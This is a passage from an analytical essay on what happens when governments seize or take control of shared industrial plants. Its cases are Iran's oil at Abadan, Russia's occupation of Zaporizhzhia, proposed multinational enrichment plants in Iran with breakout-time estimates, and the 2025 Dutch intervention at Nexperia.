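Spare capacity protected the company's customers, but it didn't stop Iran from finding buyers. Somebody would have bought cheap Iranian oil however much Kuwait was pumping. Iran's obstacle was transport, because the major oil companies controlled the world's tankers, as Brew explains, and joined Britain in an embargo. Anglo-Iranian also relied on lawsuits against any distributor that bought the oil, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2017).

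The British government added its own sanctions on 22 August 1951. It stopped exports of sugar and steel to Iran, blocked Iran's hard-currency accounts in British banks and withdrew British staff from the oilfields, according to Wikiwand's *Abadan Crisis*. About 300 administrators stayed at Abadan until the autumn.

*Oil and the US Decision to Overthrow Mosaddeq* (Brew, 2024) reports that in early 1953 the CIA concluded Iran could sell three to seven million tons of oil a year, at steep discounts, using ships outside the major companies' control. That is 9% to 20% of the 35 million tons a year Iran had been producing. The companies' control of shipping probably blocked most of the rest. That control would not last forever, though, and the new US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, expected Iran to start shipping oil in defiance of the embargo.

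The embargo depended on both spare oil capacity elsewhere and British control of tankers. Without the spare capacity, Europe would have run short of oil, and Britain's allies would probably have pressed it to settle. If Iran had been able to hire tankers, Mossadegh would have had his revenue even with Europe well supplied. Replacing Abadan's output required fields and refineries in other countries, but they could make up for its loss only because they had capacity to spare.

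Even so, the embargo did not make Iran give the industry back. Oil had brought in roughly a third of the government's budget and three-quarters of its foreign exchange, but most of the economy was farming, the harvests were good, and Mossadegh printed money to cover the deficit. Brew thinks an Iranian economy without oil might have succeeded if Mossadegh had kept political control. He lost it on 19 August 1953, in a coup that the CIA and British intelligence organised and funded. A consortium of foreign companies, with American firms holding 40%, took over in 1954, ending a standoff of more than three years.

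The consultants had claimed only that seizing a plant would bring no advantage, and by that standard the response to the seizure of Abadan worked. But Britain and the United States needed a coup to get the oil industry back, and they could hardly have attempted one against the Soviet Union, or attempt one against China today.

Abadan also differed from an Authority plant in who owned it. Many Iranians saw the company as a front for British power, and the British government was its majority shareholder. An international authority that included Iran and paid it fairly might have attracted much less anger, but it would also have had fewer ways to punish a seizure. Anglo-Iranian could call on a few other oil companies, which owned ships and shared its fear that more governments would copy Iran. The Authority would have had to persuade its member governments to organise an embargo, and the 1946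 plan's remedy for a seizure was for other governments to copy it by taking over the plants in their own countries.

### Russia captures a power station

Russian troops seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station on 4 March 2022, just over a week after the invasion began. A training building caught fire during the fighting, and people around the world watched on a live feed from the plant's security cameras. The station, on the Dnipro River in south-eastern Ukraine, is Europe's largest nuclear plant by capacity. Its six reactors can generate 5.7 gigawatts, and before the war they made about a fifth of Ukraine's electricity.

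Ukrainian operators kept some of the reactors running under Russian guard. For six months most of the power still went to Ukraine, because the lines led there, though some may have reached Russian-held towns. A team from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects civilian nuclear plants, arrived on 1 September 2022. Ten days later the operators shut down the last working reactor. In October President Putin decreed that the plant was Russian federal property.

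The plant has generated no electricity since then. All six reactors were in cold shutdown in late November 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026), and the plant needs outside electricity to cool its fuel. Russia has held the plant for more than four and a half years and has gotten very little power from it, if any.

Ukraine still lost the electricity. The dozens of reactors in France and elsewhere in Europe could do little to replace it, because Ukraine did not connect its grid to the rest of Europe's until later that March. The comparable capacity Ukraine could count on was its nine other reactors, which have about 7.4 gigawatts in total. That makes the balance ratio 1.3, so they would have had to raise their output by roughly three-quarters to replace Zaporizhzhia, which they couldn't do because reactors usually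 run near full power. Ukraine coped partly because demand fell as factories closed and millions of people fled. The rule about spare capacity therefore holds here too, if we count only capacity that can reach the customers.

A plant that produces nothing can still be useful to the country that seized it. By seizing Zaporizhzhia, Russia deprived Ukraine of a major source of power and gained something to bargain with. A draft American peace plan that leaked in November 2025 would have restarted the plant under IAEA supervision and split its electricity equally between Russia and Ukraine, so Russia would eventually have gained electricity from the seizure as well.

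### What the monitors have achieved

Foreign experts have watched this seizure from inside the plant since September 2022, which is more than the consultants of 1946 asked for. The IAEA's board of governors condemned Russia's actions in March 2022, and that September it called on Russia to stop them at the plant so that Ukraine could regain control. No board member has the kind of veto that Baruch objected to, so these resolutions passed over Russia's opposition, but Russia did not leave the plant.

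The monitors have had more success with repairs. The IAEA's *Update 337* describes how the agency got both armies to accept a local ceasefire in January 2026 so that technicians from Ukraine's grid operator could repair a backup line. Another ceasefire that September ended 18 days without outside power, according to World Nuclear News' *Zaporizhzhia reconnected to external power after 18 days* (2026). The IAEA's *Update 310* (2025) calls the agency's presence "essential" to reducing the risk of an accident. The agency is judging its own work, but it is hard to see who else could have persuaded Russia to let Ukrainian crews make the repairs.

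The plant had ten power lines before the war and now depends on one. Repairs often don't last. The Insider's *На Запорожской АЭС не хватает дизеля для аварийных генераторов*, a Russian-language news report, describes how fighting in November 2026 destroyed equipment that technicians had repaired under a ceasefire a month earlier. Attacks that month also killed plant workers.

The Zaporizhzhia plant now loses all outside power much more often. The twelfth such blackout of the war came on 13 December 2025 (IAEA, *Update 333*), the fifteenth on 26 April 2026 (IAEA, *Update 348*) and the twenty-eighth on 25 November. The plant therefore had almost as many blackouts in those last seven months as in the first four years of the war. By 1 December the head of Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, was proposing a ceasefire from 5 December to repair the power line, and Ukraine had not yet replied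 (*Russia proposes local ceasefire from Dec 5 to repair power line*, 2026).

The monitors also haven't settled who is to blame. Each side accuses the other of endangering the plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA working with Russia, Ukraine on ceasefire to repair power link* (2026), and the IAEA generally attributes damage to "military activity" without naming an army. The capture of the plant was the unmistakable signal the consultants wanted, but the attacks on its power lines are open to dispute, which makes it harder for other governments to agree on a response.

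### Operators, supplies and connections

Iran and Russia each seized an enormous, complicated plant that then produced little or nothing. These two cases give only weak support for the idea that a seizer cannot run such a plant without the people who used to run it, though that may be true of some plants.

The British experts at Abadan left, and Iran hoped to hire replacements from other countries. The output of 10.6 million barrels in 1952 was about 29,000 a day, equal to 6% of the refinery's capacity. Iran was exporting almost nothing, so this oil was mostly for use at home. Iranian staff could evidently keep part of the industry going. Nobody found out whether they could have run Abadan at full capacity, because Iran had no way to ship that much oil.

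Russia had even less reason to worry about expertise. The Zaporizhzhia reactors are a Soviet design that Rosatom builds and runs in Russia. Many of the Ukrainian operators left or refused to sign contracts with Rosatom, which must have made the work harder, but Russia could train or bring in others. It could not easily replace the plant's power lines or the reservoir that supplied its cooling water. The reservoir drained when the Kakhovka dam downstream was destroyed in June 2023. Diesel for the emergency generators has also run short. The Insider reports that the IAEA knew of no new deliveries since March 2026.

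In both cases, the plant's connections to the outside mattered most, meaning ships for Abadan and power lines and water for Zaporizhzhia. Such connections can be restored. Independent tankers might have carried some of Iran's oil, and if the fighting stopped, Russia could probably restart at least one reactor, though not quickly. A chip factory may depend far more on its staff and suppliers than either of these plants did, so an invader of Taiwan might face a problem that neither Iran nor Russia really had to solve.

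Zaporizhzhia belonged to a Ukrainian state company, and the international team arrived six months after the soldiers. At an Authority plant, foreign engineers would have been there from the start. An invader might have hesitated to shell them, or might have used them as hostages. Their governments would also have had a stake in the plant, and so perhaps a stronger motive to act. But the consultants expected those governments to respond by taking over similar plants at home, which would not have helped Ukraine, because a French reactor taken over by France would send no more electricity to Kyiv than before.

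## An international enrichment plant in Iran

The plants in the 1946 plan would have belonged to an international body, unlike Abadan and Zaporizhzhia. The most detailed later proposal for a jointly owned plant in a country that others distrust concerns Iran. Two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology designed such a plant in 2005 and 2006, and American and Iranian negotiators discussed a looser version in 2025, but nobody has built either.

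The plant would enrich uranium, which means raising its share of uranium-235. That share is 0.7% in natural uranium, around 3.5% in the fuel for most power reactors, and about 93% in the material bomb designers usually want. Modern plants use centrifuges, cylinders that spin uranium gas so fast that the heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall, leaving slightly richer gas near the centre. One centrifuge achieves very little, so engineers connect many into a cascade. The same machines can make reactor fuel or bomb material, which is why the discovery of a secret Iranian enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002 caused alarm.

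### What the IAEA's experts said about the host

In June 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, asked a group of experts whether countries could share such plants. Their report, the IAEA's *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), is mostly about costs and guaranteed fuel supplies, but it also covers what would happen if the host country took over a shared plant.

The experts called this "breaking out". The host might create a political emergency, expel the foreign staff, leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would end the inspections it requires, and run the plant alone. National plants carry the same risk, and the experts thought a shared plant was safer if its staff came from several countries and the partners' activities were intertwined. A breakout would at least alienate the partners and warn everyone else, and the experts hoped the warning would come "within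 the 3 months necessary to do something about it". Three months is also the notice a country must give before it leaves the treaty.

The experts kept the 1946 plan's idea that seizing a plant would warn other countries, but they did not ask for a reserve of matching plants elsewhere. They saw having fewer plants as an advantage of sharing, because there would be fewer sites for inspectors to watch and thieves to target. Instead of a reserve, they suggested that the host could give up its right to leave the treaty, agree that inspections would continue if it left, or promise to return the equipment. A government that has just expelled foreign engineers is unlikely to return the centrifuges. The experts admitted that shared plants would not serve their full purpose unless other countries responded firmly to serious violations.

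They listed three kinds of site: a country that already has the technology, a country that doesn't, and a site whose special legal status limits the host's jurisdiction. They associated breakout mainly with hosts that lacked the technology. A legitimate plant in such a country could also hide a secret one, because it would account for purchases, trained staff and traces of enriched uranium that would otherwise look suspicious.

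Europe already had two working examples. Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company, had a plant in each country but designed them in Britain, made its centrifuges in the Netherlands and did its research in Germany. A government that left could keep its plant running but would have trouble building new machines. EURODIF had a single plant, in France, and only France had access to the technology. Its other partners, which originally included Iran, paid for a share of the output. The IAEA group preferred EURODIF's arrangement when most of the partners didn't know how to enrich uranium. Iran later got most of its investment back but never received any fuel, and Iranian officials have cited this ever since as a reason not to depend on plants abroad.

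### Thomson and Forden's plan

*Iran as a Pioneer Case for Multilateral Nuclear Arrangements* (Thomson and Forden, 2006) proposed building a new enrichment plant in Iran that the partners would own and run together, another option in the experts' report. Sir John Thomson had been a senior British diplomat, and Geoffrey Forden had worked for the UN weapons inspectors in Iraq. They thought Western governments were heading for a choice between bombing Iran and letting it do as it pleased.

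*Multilateral Enrichment in Iran Is An Investment in Nonproliferation*, a September 2006 article in The Forward, gave the details of a plan for a jointly owned enrichment plant in Iran. Iran, Britain, France and Germany would sign a treaty setting up a commercial partnership, with the governments as shareholders, and other countries could join. A board would set policy, control the budget and hire an international company to run the plant. Non-Iranians would hold the key management jobs and make up the majority of every shift. Iran would lease all its enrichment equipment to the partnership and promise not to enrich uranium anywhere else.

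The partnership would also lease about 50,000 centrifuges from Urenco and install them in batches, the first within a few months and the last at least seven years later. Until the first batch was running, the partnership would use Iran's own P1 machines. Iran had bought the P1 design from A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who had taken it from Urenco's Dutch operations in the 1970s. The P1 was so inefficient that Thomson and Forden did not expect Iran's existing machines to make enough material for a bomb in the meantime.

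Opaque casings would hide the sensitive parts of each type of centrifuge from the other side's engineers. Only Urenco nationals would handle those parts of the Urenco machines. The Urenco machines would also carry self-destruct mechanisms to "deter and spoil expropriation".

Thomson and Forden expected the finished plant to be large enough to fuel the twenty reactors Iran planned to have by 2035, with about half its output left over for other countries.

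### How long a seized plant would need

Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units, or SWU. Suppose a plant turns *F* kilograms of uranium into *P* kilograms of product and *W* kilograms of waste, with uranium-235 fractions *x*F, *x*P and *x*W. The work required is

S = P·V(*x*P) + W·V(*x*W) − F·V(*x*F), where V(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)).

Enriching natural uranium to 93% uranium-235 takes about 200 SWU per kilogram of product if the waste still contains 0.3% uranium-235. The IAEA uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as the approximate amount needed for a bomb. About 27 kilograms of 93% enriched uranium contains that much, and producing it takes about 5,400 SWU.

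Whoever seized the plant would probably do better to start with reactor fuel. The IAEA experts pointed out that six-tenths of the work of making bomb-grade uranium is done by the time uranium is enriched to 3.5%, which leaves about 2,150 separative work units (SWU). Dividing that by a plant's annual capacity gives the shortest time its centrifuges would need to finish.

The experts put the capacity of Japan's enrichment plant at 1.05 million SWU a year. They put world demand in 2004 at 38 million SWU, or roughly 86,000 for each of the world's 440 or so power reactors. At that rate, Thomson and Forden's plant would need a capacity of about 3.5 million SWU a year, or 70 per centrifuge, to supply forty reactors.

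The 2015 nuclear deal let Iran run a much smaller plant, enriching uranium with 5,060 centrifuges of its original type. At about 0.9 SWU a year each, their total capacity was roughly 4,600 SWU a year.

| Plant | Capacity (SWU a year) | One bomb's material from natural uranium | From 3.5% reactor fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran's, under the 2015 deal | 4,600 | 14 months | Under 6 months |
| Japan's, about 2004 | 1.05 million | 1.9 days | 18 hours |
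| Thomson and Forden's, complete | 3.5 million | 14 hours | 5 hours |

The deal also let Iran keep a small stock of low-enriched uranium, which would shorten the 14 months to about a year. American officials gave the same figure at the time, so the method seems to work.

A commercial plant's cascades are set up to make reactor fuel. To make bomb-grade uranium, engineers would have to reconnect them or pass the gas through several times, while making sure that the bomb-grade uranium didn't build up and start a chain reaction. The experts estimated that an established plant would need "as little as a few months" to make enough for one bomb. For a plant as large as Thomson and Forden's, almost all of that time would be spent on preparation, which a government could plan secretly before the seizure.

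The experts' estimate of "a few months" is closer to the "some months" of the twelve scientists of April 1946 than to the consultants' "year or more". However, the consultants were estimating the time needed to build enough bombs for a war, while the experts counted only the time needed to make the material for one bomb. Once converted, a plant this large could make enough material for William Laurence's fifty bombs in about four weeks from natural uranium, or eleven days from reactor fuel. Whoever seized the plant would still have to build the bombs, which could easily take longer than making the uranium.

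### Know-how, self-destruction and the owners' resolve

Critics of shared plants worry that the host will learn how to build its own. The IAEA experts listed wider access to know-how among the drawbacks of building new shared plants. Thomson and Forden replied that Iranians would gain from working beside Western technicians but would not "automatically or quickly" become sophisticated. Casings would help hide the centrifuges' rotors and bearings, the hardest parts to copy. They would do less to hide the everyday work of running a large plant, such as keeping the gas pure and finding leaks, and that knowledge would be useful in a secret plant.

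In hindsight this worry looks smaller than it did in 2006. Even without a shared plant, Iran later developed and installed centrifuges several times better than the P1. A partnership might have taught its engineers some things sooner, but the foreign staff would also have known what those engineers were working on.

Self-destruct mechanisms would have to be almost perfect. If 1% of the 50,000 centrifuges survived, Iran would have 500 machines with a capacity of 35,000 SWU a year, enough to turn reactor fuel into material for one bomb in about three weeks. To delay this by a year, the mechanisms could leave no more than about thirty machines working. This is a worst case, because the survivors would be scattered through wrecked cascades, and Iranian engineers would have to reconnect them without ever having seen inside one. Even so, destroying only 90% of the centrifuges would gain very little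 time.

Centrifuges are easy to break because they spin almost as fast as their materials can withstand. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, ruined about a thousand at Natanz around 2009 by changing their speed. But thousands more survived, and Iran replaced the broken ones within months.

In their article, Thomson and Forden did not explain who would give the order to destroy the centrifuges, or how it would reach them if soldiers held the control room. An automatic trigger would need no order, but it might wreck the plant during a power failure, and a commercial operator would be tempted to make it hard to set off. Anyone who wants to disable captured chipmaking machines remotely faces much the same choice between an order and an automatic trigger. Destroying the centrifuges would also leave the uranium behind. With a stock of reactor fuel, a hidden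 plant the size of the one Iran had under the 2015 deal could make enough uranium for a bomb in under six months instead of fourteen, so the partnership would have to ship its fuel abroad as soon as it was made.

Thomson and Forden thought Iran was unlikely to take over the plant, because it would be seizing the property of powerful governments and announcing that it wanted a bomb long before it had one to defend itself with. They granted that a takeover was "feasible, and cannot be dismissed", but argued that a government bent on getting the bomb would do better to refuse the scheme, which would only create dangers it could otherwise avoid. This is a good answer to the fear that Iran would sign the treaty as a trick, but it deals less well with a later government that inherits the plant and has different aims.

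North Korea had already shown how slowly other countries could respond. It expelled the IAEA's inspectors in December 2002 and announced the next month that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Despite these clear signals, the Security Council imposed no sanctions on its nuclear programme until October 2006, after its first nuclear test. North Korea owned its plants, though, and European governments might have moved faster over a plant that they owned and that had their citizens inside.

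Their enrichment plants at home would have been of little use. World enrichment capacity was about 50 million SWU a year in 2005, so the balance ratio after a seizure of the finished plant would have been around 14. But Britain and France already had bombs, and Iran's Arab neighbours had neither bombs nor enrichment plants. Protecting those neighbours as the consultants intended would have required a similar plant in Saudi Arabia. The IAEA's experts understandably wanted fewer such plants.

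### The consortium of 2025 and the quarrel over where to put it

During the talks that led to the 2015 deal, an article from the Arms Control Association also suggested that Iran put its advanced centrifuges in a regional, multinational plant instead of a national one. Princeton SPIA's *After the Deal* (2015) considered what would happen in ten years, when some of the deal's main limits would begin to expire, and again raised the possibility of a partnership with Iran. President Trump left it in 2018, and Iran began breaking the deal's limits the following year.

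Iran and the United States resumed talks in April 2025, with Oman as mediator, but the talks soon stalled over whether Iran could enrich uranium at all. Press reports in May said that Iran had suggested a joint venture with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Its neighbours would help pay for the plant and could see what happened inside, but the centrifuges would be in Iran. At the end of the month the Americans sent a proposal that also included a regional consortium. Accounts of the terms differed, particularly on whether Iran could temporarily continue some enrichment at home, but the Americans wanted Iranian enrichment to end eventually. An Iranian official told reporters that a consortium based in Iran might be worth considering, but that one based elsewhere was bound to fail.

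Each side could therefore support a consortium while meaning something the other would reject. If the plant were in Iran, the partners would have to rely on a takeover being visible and on their own willingness to respond within a few months. Iran could not seize a plant in Oman or the Emirates by sending in the police, but it would then depend on its neighbours for fuel, which it was unlikely to find reassuring after EURODIF.

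The press also mentioned an island in the Persian Gulf as a compromise. A plant on an Iranian island, such as Kish or Qeshm, would be easier to isolate than one on the mainland, but Iranian troops could still reach it within hours. Tehran would object to an island belonging to another country for the same reason it would object to a plant anywhere else abroad.

Urenco once faced a milder version of this problem. In the early 1970s enriching uranium in Germany was politically sensitive, so the partners put the first German-owned capacity in the Netherlands, according to the IAEA experts. Germany later got its own plant at Gronau. But West Germany and the Netherlands were allies, and nobody in Bonn seriously expected the Dutch to cut off Germany's fuel. Iran had no comparable relationship with any likely host.

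Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, rejected the American proposal on 4 June 2025. Israel attacked Iran nine days later, before the next round of talks, and the United States bombed Iran's main enrichment sites on 22 June. A second, much longer war began on 28 February 2026.

By late 2026 negotiators were discussing enrichment in Iran again. Weiss (2026), in *Trump reportedly agrees to allow uranium enrichment in Iran*, cited a report by the Saudi channel Al Arabiya that Washington had accepted enrichment to 3.67% on Iranian territory under a plan from Pakistan and Qatar. The White House had called this a "red line" as recently as April. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, covered the Al Arabiya report in *US, Iran Nearing Preliminary Nuclear Deal* (2026) but said only that the two sides might soon reach preliminary agreements. Iran said it would discuss its nuclear proposal only after Washington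 met seven demands, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran reviews mediators' proposals on nuclear program's future*. In late November the two sides still had not announced a meeting or agreed on an agenda or text (Libnanews' *Iran–US*).

The terms Weiss listed do not include a consortium, though negotiators may still have one in mind. Without one, Iran would get the location it wanted, and its neighbours would get no share in the plant. Other countries would then have no seizure to warn them and would depend on inspectors, as they would have under the Soviet proposal of 1947.

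They would also have to deal with the uranium Iran has already enriched. The IAEA puts the stock at 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, according to Business Standard's *Iran reviewing Qatar's proposals on nuclear deal with US amid war*, but inspectors cannot confirm this until Iran lets them back into the bombed sites. That is enough for about ten bombs, and about 97% of the enrichment work needed to make them is done. A plant with the capacity Iran had under the 2015 deal could finish the work for one bomb in about eleven days. *Iran offers uranium compromise as part of plan to break US deadlock* (Harisi, 2026) reports that Iran offered in September to dilute the stock and transfer it to a third party. If it did so, even a plant entirely under Iran's control would again need months to enrich enough uranium for a bomb.

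## The Dutch takeover of control at Nexperia in 2025

In the autumn of 2025 the Dutch government gave itself a veto over decisions at Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner. Four days later China blocked exports from the company's main packaging plant, and before the end of October Honda had halted a car factory in Mexico for lack of chips. No government has yet seized a factory that makes advanced chips. Nexperia is the nearest case, though its chips are much simpler and no troops or police occupied any of its sites.

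### Wafers from Europe, packaging in Asia

Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, sells transistors, diodes and other basic parts. It ships more than 110 billion of them a year, according to the October edition of Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025). Carmakers use them to operate headlights, airbags and anti-lock brakes, as ClickOrlando's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* (2026) reports. Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026) puts the company's 2025 revenue at $2.04 billion, which works out at less than two cents a part.

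Wingtech, a Chinese company listed in Shanghai, bought Nexperia in 2019. Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, was also Nexperia's chief executive when the trouble began.

Nexperia makes most of its wafers in Hamburg and Manchester, then ships them to plants in Asia that cut them into chips, package the chips and test them. Two of those plants, at Dongguan and Wuxi, are in China, and the others are in Malaysia and the Philippines. The head of Nexperia's Chinese unit said in Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* that about 70% of the company's shipments came from Dongguan before the dispute. So most of the chips were made in Europe and finished in China, and many then went back to customers in Europe.

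### The order, the export ban and the shortage

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that the government had not used since then. In a letter to the lower house of parliament, Tweede Kamer's *Bedrijfslevenbeleid* (2025), he wrote that Zhang was improperly moving production equipment, money and know-how to a foreign company that Zhang controlled, and that there were plans to close or shrink the European sites once enough had been moved. Wingtech rejects the accusations against it and Zhang.

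The order let the minister block or reverse company decisions that might harm Nexperia's future in Europe, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). For up to a year, Nexperia would need permission to relocate parts of the business or dismiss its executives. The order allowed production and exports to continue, and Karremans wrote that they must continue. He described the state's role as supervision and said reports of a takeover were wrong.

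Nexperia was already under pressure from the United States, which on 29 September had extended its export restrictions to firms at least half owned by companies on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Nexperia's owner, Wingtech, had been on that list since December 2024.

On 1 October several of Nexperia's directors went to the Enterprise Chamber, the division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that investigates corporate mismanagement. According to Just Auto, Wingtech complains that the judges first acted that day without hearing its side. After a hearing on 7 October, the court suspended Zhang for the duration of the case, appointed a director with the deciding vote and put all but one of Nexperia's shares under an administrator. Wingtech still owned the shares but could no longer use them to run the company. The court's measures were legally separate from the minister's order, so Zhang did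 not get his job back when the minister later withdrew from the dispute.

China had responded before that hearing, on 4 October, when its commerce ministry barred Nexperia's Chinese unit and its subcontractors from exporting certain finished parts and sub-assemblies. Nexperia warned its customers on 9 October that it could no longer fully guarantee supplies, according to the German carmakers' association, VDA (2025). A week later the European carmakers' association said stocks would generally last "only a few weeks". Other firms made the same kinds of chips, but approving them as suppliers of specific parts and raising their output would take several months, according to European Rubber Journal's *ACEA calls for immediate resolution to critical chip supply shortage*.

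The company then began to split, with each side withholding what the other needed. Caixin Global's *Wingtech's Nexperia China Unit Tells Staff to Ignore Dutch Parent* (2025) reported that on 18 October the Chinese unit published instructions telling its staff to disregard head office. Head office stopped supplying wafers directly to the Chinese plants around the end of the month. The November edition of Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025) said that the unit had refused to pay for wafers and had opened unauthorised bank accounts. The Chinese unit replied that head office owed the Dongguan plant more than 1 billion yuan ($140 million), China Daily (2025) reported.

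Honda began cutting output in the United States and Canada on 27 October and halted its plant at Celaya, Mexico, the next day. That plant had built more than 190,000 vehicles the year before, according to The Japan Times (2025). Transport Topics reported that Honda was halving output at its Canadian factory and that European carmakers thought they might have to stop production within days. Honda later expected chip shortages to reduce its North American sales by about 110,000 vehicles and its operating profit by 150 billion yen, roughly a billion dollars, in the year to March 2026, according to SemiMedia. The expected loss of profit equals about half of Nexperia's annual revenue.

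The Dutch and Chinese governments backed down fairly quickly. On 1 November, after a trade deal with the United States, China announced that it would exempt some Nexperia chips from the ban. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, which he called "a constructive step" in the Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025). Some people took this to mean that Wingtech had regained control of Nexperia. *Netherlands Hands Back Control of Chip Maker Nexperia to Chinese Owner* (Calatayud and Kirby, 2025) includes a correction explaining that the court's measures still applied.

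### Two companies with one owner

Since then Nexperia has operated as two businesses. The Dutch side consists of the head office and the plants in Europe, Malaysia and the Philippines. The Chinese side consists of five subsidiaries, including the Dongguan and Wuxi plants, and Nexperia says it has had no control over them since October 2025.

In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation and kept Zhang suspended. Rechtspraak's summary of the decision, *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, says there are indications that he changed the company's strategy under the threat of sanctions, without internal consultation. It also says that the rift after the court's first measures severely disrupted production.

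Wingtech is seeking $8 billion from the Dutch state, according to Cybernews' *Nexperia takes Wingtech and founder to court over alleged $2B damages*, though lawyers doubt it will get that much. In May 2026, Wingtech also sued Nexperia and three of its executives in Dongguan for 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion). The court there has frozen the Dutch side's shares in the five Chinese subsidiaries until August 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* (2026).

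In November 2026 Nexperia sued in the Netherlands against Wingtech, Zhang and two of the Chinese units. According to The Standard's *Nexperia sues Wingtech and its founder, demanding compensation for damages*, Wingtech said the suit claimed $2 billion and accused the defendants, among other things, of building a separate Chinese supply chain that competed with the Dutch side.

Wingtech says that the officials whom the Dutch court put in charge proposed splitting the company, with Wingtech keeping the Chinese companies and outside investors taking a controlling stake in the rest. It rejected this as "expropriation". The officials deny that they are trying to divide the company, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber let them explore long-term solutions and ordered Wingtech not to obstruct them, with fines of up to €300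 million. In practice, each country's courts can control only the part of the company within their reach. Wingtech will appeal, and says that the ruling has no effect in China (Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*).

The split has hurt both sides financially. Nexperia booked one-off losses of $1.18 billion for 2025. Wingtech's sales in the first half of 2026 fell more than 90% from a year earlier, and its auditor could not verify 57% of its assets. Nexperia's interim chief executive, Stefan Tilger, still thinks the two halves could reunite, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *安世半导体CEO：仍有可能与中国业务重新整合* (2026).

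### A small market share and a large shortage

In the terms used for Abadan, this was a mild seizure by the host. The Dutch state took neither the shares nor the buildings, and the main wafer plants, which are in Germany and Britain, kept running. China could still see it almost immediately, because Wingtech was the owner and its founder had lost control. The Dutch public learned of the order only on 12 October, eight days after China had responded to it. A ministerial order and a court ruling were a much less dramatic signal than the one in the 1946 plan, and they left plenty of room for argument.

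The order kept the wafer plants and their know-how in Europe, as Karremans wanted, but it did not produce any more chips. After China blocked Dongguan, the Dutch side still had the packaging plants in Malaysia and the Philippines, which had handled at most 30% of shipments. Its balance ratio for packaging within the company was therefore at most 0.3/0.7, or 0.43.

The lost supply looked far easier to replace across the whole market. Nexperia puts its share of its markets at 9.8%. If 70% of that came from Dongguan, the ban removed about 6.9% of supply. The ratio of remaining to lost supply was then 13.6, so other producers had to raise output by only 7.4%. This estimate is rough because the market share measures sales and the 70% measures shipments. The numbers are almost the same as for Iranian crude in 1951, which the CIA thought other producers could easily replace. *Chip shortage puts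 German carmakers in a tight spot* (Wetzel, 2025) gives Nexperia 40% of the global market, but that figure, if it is right at all, probably describes a narrower group of parts. Even at 40%, the ratio would be 2.6.

Factories stopped anyway because the carmakers had weeks of stock and needed months to approve other suppliers. A lack of manufacturing capacity mattered less. A refinery can usually adapt to another country's crude, but a carmaker has to test a replacement chip before using it in the brakes. The chips cost under two cents each, so carmakers could have stored several months' supply quite cheaply. Finished AI processors cost thousands of dollars each and go out of date within a few years, so their buyers would find it much harder to stockpile them.

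China also acted within four days, far sooner than the 1946 consultants expected the other hosts to act. It could move that fast because it only had to forbid exports, not convert a plant or build anything. China announced exemptions four weeks into the ban, and the Netherlands suspended its order 50 days after issuing it. But China could not get Zhang reinstated, because the minister had no power to overrule the court.

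### Whole plants and stages of one chain

The events at Nexperia resemble the response to a seizure that the consultants of 1946 had in mind. The Dutch authorities took control of the company, and its Dutch head office then lost control of the plants in China. Under the 1946 plan each country would have kept a similar plant, but Nexperia's plants did different jobs, so the split broke the production chain.

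Suppose countries A and B jointly own a company that makes 100 chips a month, and each takes 50. Making a chip requires a wafer plant and a packaging plant. If each country takes over the plants on its soil, a country that can make wafers for *w* chips a month and package *p* chips a month can produce only the smaller of the two amounts, min(*w*, *p*).

| Where the plants are | A's chips before the split | B's chips before the split | A's chips afterwards | B's chips afterwards |
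|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of each stage in each country | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| All wafers in A, all packaging in B | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Both stages entirely in B | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 |

If each country has a plant that does both stages, country A neither gains nor loses by seizing the one on its soil. Country B can carry on without A, as the consultants wanted, so its supply is secure.

When each country has only one stage of production, A loses all its chips if it seizes a plant. That is a much stronger deterrent, as long as A understands what will happen. But B also loses all its chips, although it did nothing wrong, and it has no reserve. Its only remedy is to make A suffer until A gives in.

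The chain can also break without a seizure. Suppose war, fire or a political quarrel has a 5% chance each year of shutting down everything in A, and independently the same chance in B. If both have whole plants, the chance that production stops in both is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If each has only one stage, either shutdown stops all production, and the chance is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. Splitting the stages makes a deliberate seizure less attractive, but it makes a total stoppage from these other causes about 39 times as likely.

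Nexperia came close to the second arrangement. The Dutch side had nearly all the wafer capacity and at most 30% of the packaging, so it could still finish up to 30 chips out of every 100. The Chinese side had the rest of the packaging but almost no wafer supply of its own. Its production capacity left it worse off, but head office estimated in November 2025 that it had enough wafers and finished products in stock for several months, while carmakers had only weeks or days of supply left. In such a standoff, the side that runs out first is under more pressure to settle.

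In his letter to the Tweede Kamer, Karremans argued that preserving this mutual dependence would make Europe's supply more secure. He was right compared with the third row of the table, because if Zhang had moved the European wafer plants' work to China, as Karremans feared, Europe would have had no hold over China in return. But mutual dependence also gave China the power to stop European car factories within weeks, and only plants elsewhere that could do both stages would have removed that power.

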